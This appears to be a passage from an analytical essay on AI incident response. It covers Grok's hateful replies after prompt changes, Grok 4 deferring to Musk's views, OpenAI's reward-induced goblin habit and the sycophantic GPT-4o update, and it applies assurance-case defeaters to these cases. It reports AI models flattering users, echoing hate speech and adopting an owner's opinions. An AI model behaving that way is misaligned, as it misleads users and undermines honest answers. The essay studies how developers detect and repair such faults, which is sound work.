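Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on his social network, X. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and the chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to posts about baseball and video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers (Associated Press in Newsday, 2025). She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and Grok's made nearly identical points.

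xAI fixed the fault that day by restoring the earlier prompt. But on 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. xAI later blamed the same unauthorised change. If that is right, either the repair took longer to reach every reply than the company's account suggests, or the altered prompt had effects that outlasted it.

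The July failure began with an update to the code around Grok at about 11 p.m. on the 7th. The update added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt, according to xAI's statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. CBS News reports that on the same day the company was deleting posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

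xAI ran ablations, removing instructions to see which ones had caused Grok's behavior. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists three. The first was not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and the second was to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The third was to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response". xAI found that this third instruction made Grok go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech.

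That third instruction resembles the line in ChatGPT's old prompt about matching the user's vibe. xAI's finding makes it more plausible that the line made HH worse, although Grok was a different model and xAI published no figures. OpenAI has not reported a similar experiment on its own prompt.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Musk gave a different impression on 12 July, when he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. He may have meant Grok's political leanings in general. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also thinks training probably played a part, and points to a separate prompt change over the 4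 July weekend that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

xAI was also patching Grok 4, its newest model, that month. Asked what it thought about a subject, Grok 4 would search for what xAI or Musk had said and align itself with that, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. xAI added an instruction against this to the prompt and wrote there that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports. OpenAI never labelled its Sunday edit this clearly, which is why outsiders still have to ask whether it was a failed fix, a stopgap or a mistaken diagnosis.

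### The goblins

In 2026, OpenAI used a prompt instruction to suppress a habit that it knew came from training. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins heavily in their metaphors. OpenAI measured a 175 per cent rise in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but did not find it alarming.

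The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found a clue in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy's reward signal had favoured replies with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to replies without the prompt. OpenAI thinks later training may have strengthened the habit by using the model's own replies about goblins as examples.

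OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding agent, not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the instruction appeared twice.

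OpenAI gives no figure for how well this worked. It offers a command that removes the instruction for users who want "to let the creatures run free", so it evidently expects the model to still have the habit. The case is a close technical parallel to HH, since a reward signal for style had unexpected effects in both, but OpenAI patched GPT-5.5 and left it in service.

### How an incident defeats a safety argument

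In some industries, engineers set out the reasons for trusting a system as an assurance case, a tree of claims that rests on evidence. They call anything that would break the argument a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence for a claim is inadequate, and it applies even if the claim is true.

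OpenAI could have used its offline evaluations and A/B test to support the claim that HH had no serious sycophancy problem. That claim has two rebutting defeaters, meaning evidence directly against it. One is the reply that praised a joke business plan, if it is genuine. The other is OpenAI's own admission of a general pattern, which counts for more.

The testers' remark that HH felt off also undercut the evidence, because it suggested that the tests were missing something. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure they discuss is:

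support = (P(e | claim true) − P(e | claim false)) / (P(e | claim true) + P(e | claim false))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that is equally likely either way scores 0. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which did not test for sycophancy, would score about 0. Under the invented rates used earlier for HH, 60 per cent of sound models and 80 per cent of sycophantic ones would win the A/B test, so the win scores −0.14. Testers would be uneasy about 15 per cent of sound models and 60 per cent of sycophantic ones, so their unease scores −0.6. These scores would be the same if HH had turned out to be fine.

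If the Sunday edit had stopped HH from flattering anyone, the claim would have become true, but OpenAI would have had no better grounds for believing it, because its tests still could not detect flattery. The edit would also have made the earlier test results less relevant, since OpenAI had presumably run those tests with a different prompt. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers have checked a method of judging test results only against a previous version of the system. That check is useless if the requirements have since changed.

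The rollback dealt with the bad replies more reliably, but it did not improve the evidence either. GG had passed the same review, and the only further evidence for it was a month of ordinary use. OpenAI addressed this weakness on 2 May, when it promised to test for sycophancy and take testers' doubts more seriously.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes that the developer investigate each potential defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the safety case. If the defeater is sound, the developer must change the argument or the AI system. Otherwise the developer must refute it or explicitly accept it as a remaining doubt, and the safety case is incomplete until then. Under this standard, OpenAI could still have launched HH over its testers' doubts, but only after showing that those doubts were mistaken or openly accepting the risk.

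*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that reviewers record why they dismissed a defeater and which assumption they relied on, so that they can reopen the question if circumstances change. A card for HH might have recorded that OpenAI dismissed the testers' unease because users preferred the model, on the assumption that users don't prefer replies that are bad for them. Anyone who reread it on the Friday, when a user called ChatGPT a yes-man, would have known to check that assumption. Full assurance cases are slow and expensive, so a company that updates a chatbot every month may not want to write one each time, but a card like this would take a few minutes.

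Grok's July failure violated one of Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions for sound testing, that the software tested is the software in use. xAI says that it tests each new Grok model with its specialised system prompt before release, but the code update added unintended instructions, so those tests did not cover the system that answered people on 8 July. Deleting the instructions stopped the bad replies but did not explain how untested text had reached the public for the second time in two months.

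In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had actually introduced after May and whether its evaluations before either update had shown any warning signs. In its July statement, xAI said only that it had added monitoring and pre-release processes.

### What decided between a patch and a withdrawal

A company could choose its response according to where the cause of the fault lies. If the cause is text around the model, deleting the text should cure the fault, whereas an instruction can only counter a tendency in the weights, not remove it. The final repairs to Grok and GPT-4o fit this rule. OpenAI's response to the goblins doesn't, because the company patched a habit it had traced to training. The rule also doesn't explain why xAI switched Grok off in July for a fault it could cure by deleting a few lines.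 A company has to respond before it knows the cause, and its staff may get the cause wrong, as McLaughlin seems to have done when he blamed ChatGPT's old prompt.

How widely a behaviour appears is also a poor guide to whether a patch will work. In May, Grok brought up South Africa in reply to almost any question, yet undoing one prompt change largely stopped it. It matters more whether the company can separate the unwanted behaviour from the rest of the product. OpenAI could list the unwanted creatures, and Google could switch off images of people and leave the rest of Gemini running. Flattery can appear in any conversation, and ChatGPT had no separate feature that OpenAI could switch off to stop it.

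How easily a company could verify a repair distinguishes the cases better. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, so that repair was easy to check. After the July failure, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered it to confirm that Grok no longer responded in the same way. Google promised extensive testing before it restored images of people, and that took months. OpenAI had no quick way to check HH under the new prompt, and it avoided the need by returning to a model whose behaviour it already knew.

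Checks of this kind can still be falsely reassuring, because rerunning known failures doesn't reveal new ones. The Decoder describes an example from earlier in 2025, when xAI removed an instruction that had shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. Grok's answers about the two men stayed softer than before, which suggests something besides the prompt was shaping the answers.

Severity seems to affect how long a company leaves a faulty product running while repairing it. OpenAI let goblin references increase for months, but xAI took Grok offline the day it noticed the praise for Hitler. Severity doesn't determine the kind of repair, though. Grok's May failure was also serious, but xAI didn't need to shut it down because it could restore the old prompt within hours. HH's severity was harder to judge because most of its flattery was merely irritating, but a few of its replies could have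 endangered someone.

The last candidate is whether a sound earlier version exists, which largely determines how much users lose in a withdrawal. Google's image feature was three weeks old and had no earlier version to restore, so users went without images of people for half a year. Going back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have meant giving up a newer model for one that also talked about goblins, though less often. OpenAI was in an unusually good position in April 2025 because it could restore GG, the previous version of GPT-4o. GG had faults too, but it only needed to be clearly better than HH, the sycophantic update.

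Publicity could also explain some of these choices. Google paused its image generation in the week the images went viral, and OpenAI withdrew HH while mocking screenshots were spreading. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a week in the summer of 2026 when companies again pulled AI features within days of releasing them. Withdrawing a product normally risks a company's reputation, but once the fault is widely known, much of that damage is already done, and leaving the product up may look worse.

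Publicity is hard to separate from severity, because shocking replies spread fastest. But it can't fully explain how companies responded. xAI's May failure made headlines, and the company restored the prompt. OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini update in June 2025 because of its own monitoring, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had used it. Quiet withdrawals may be more common than these examples suggest, since outsiders usually hear about one only if the company announces it.
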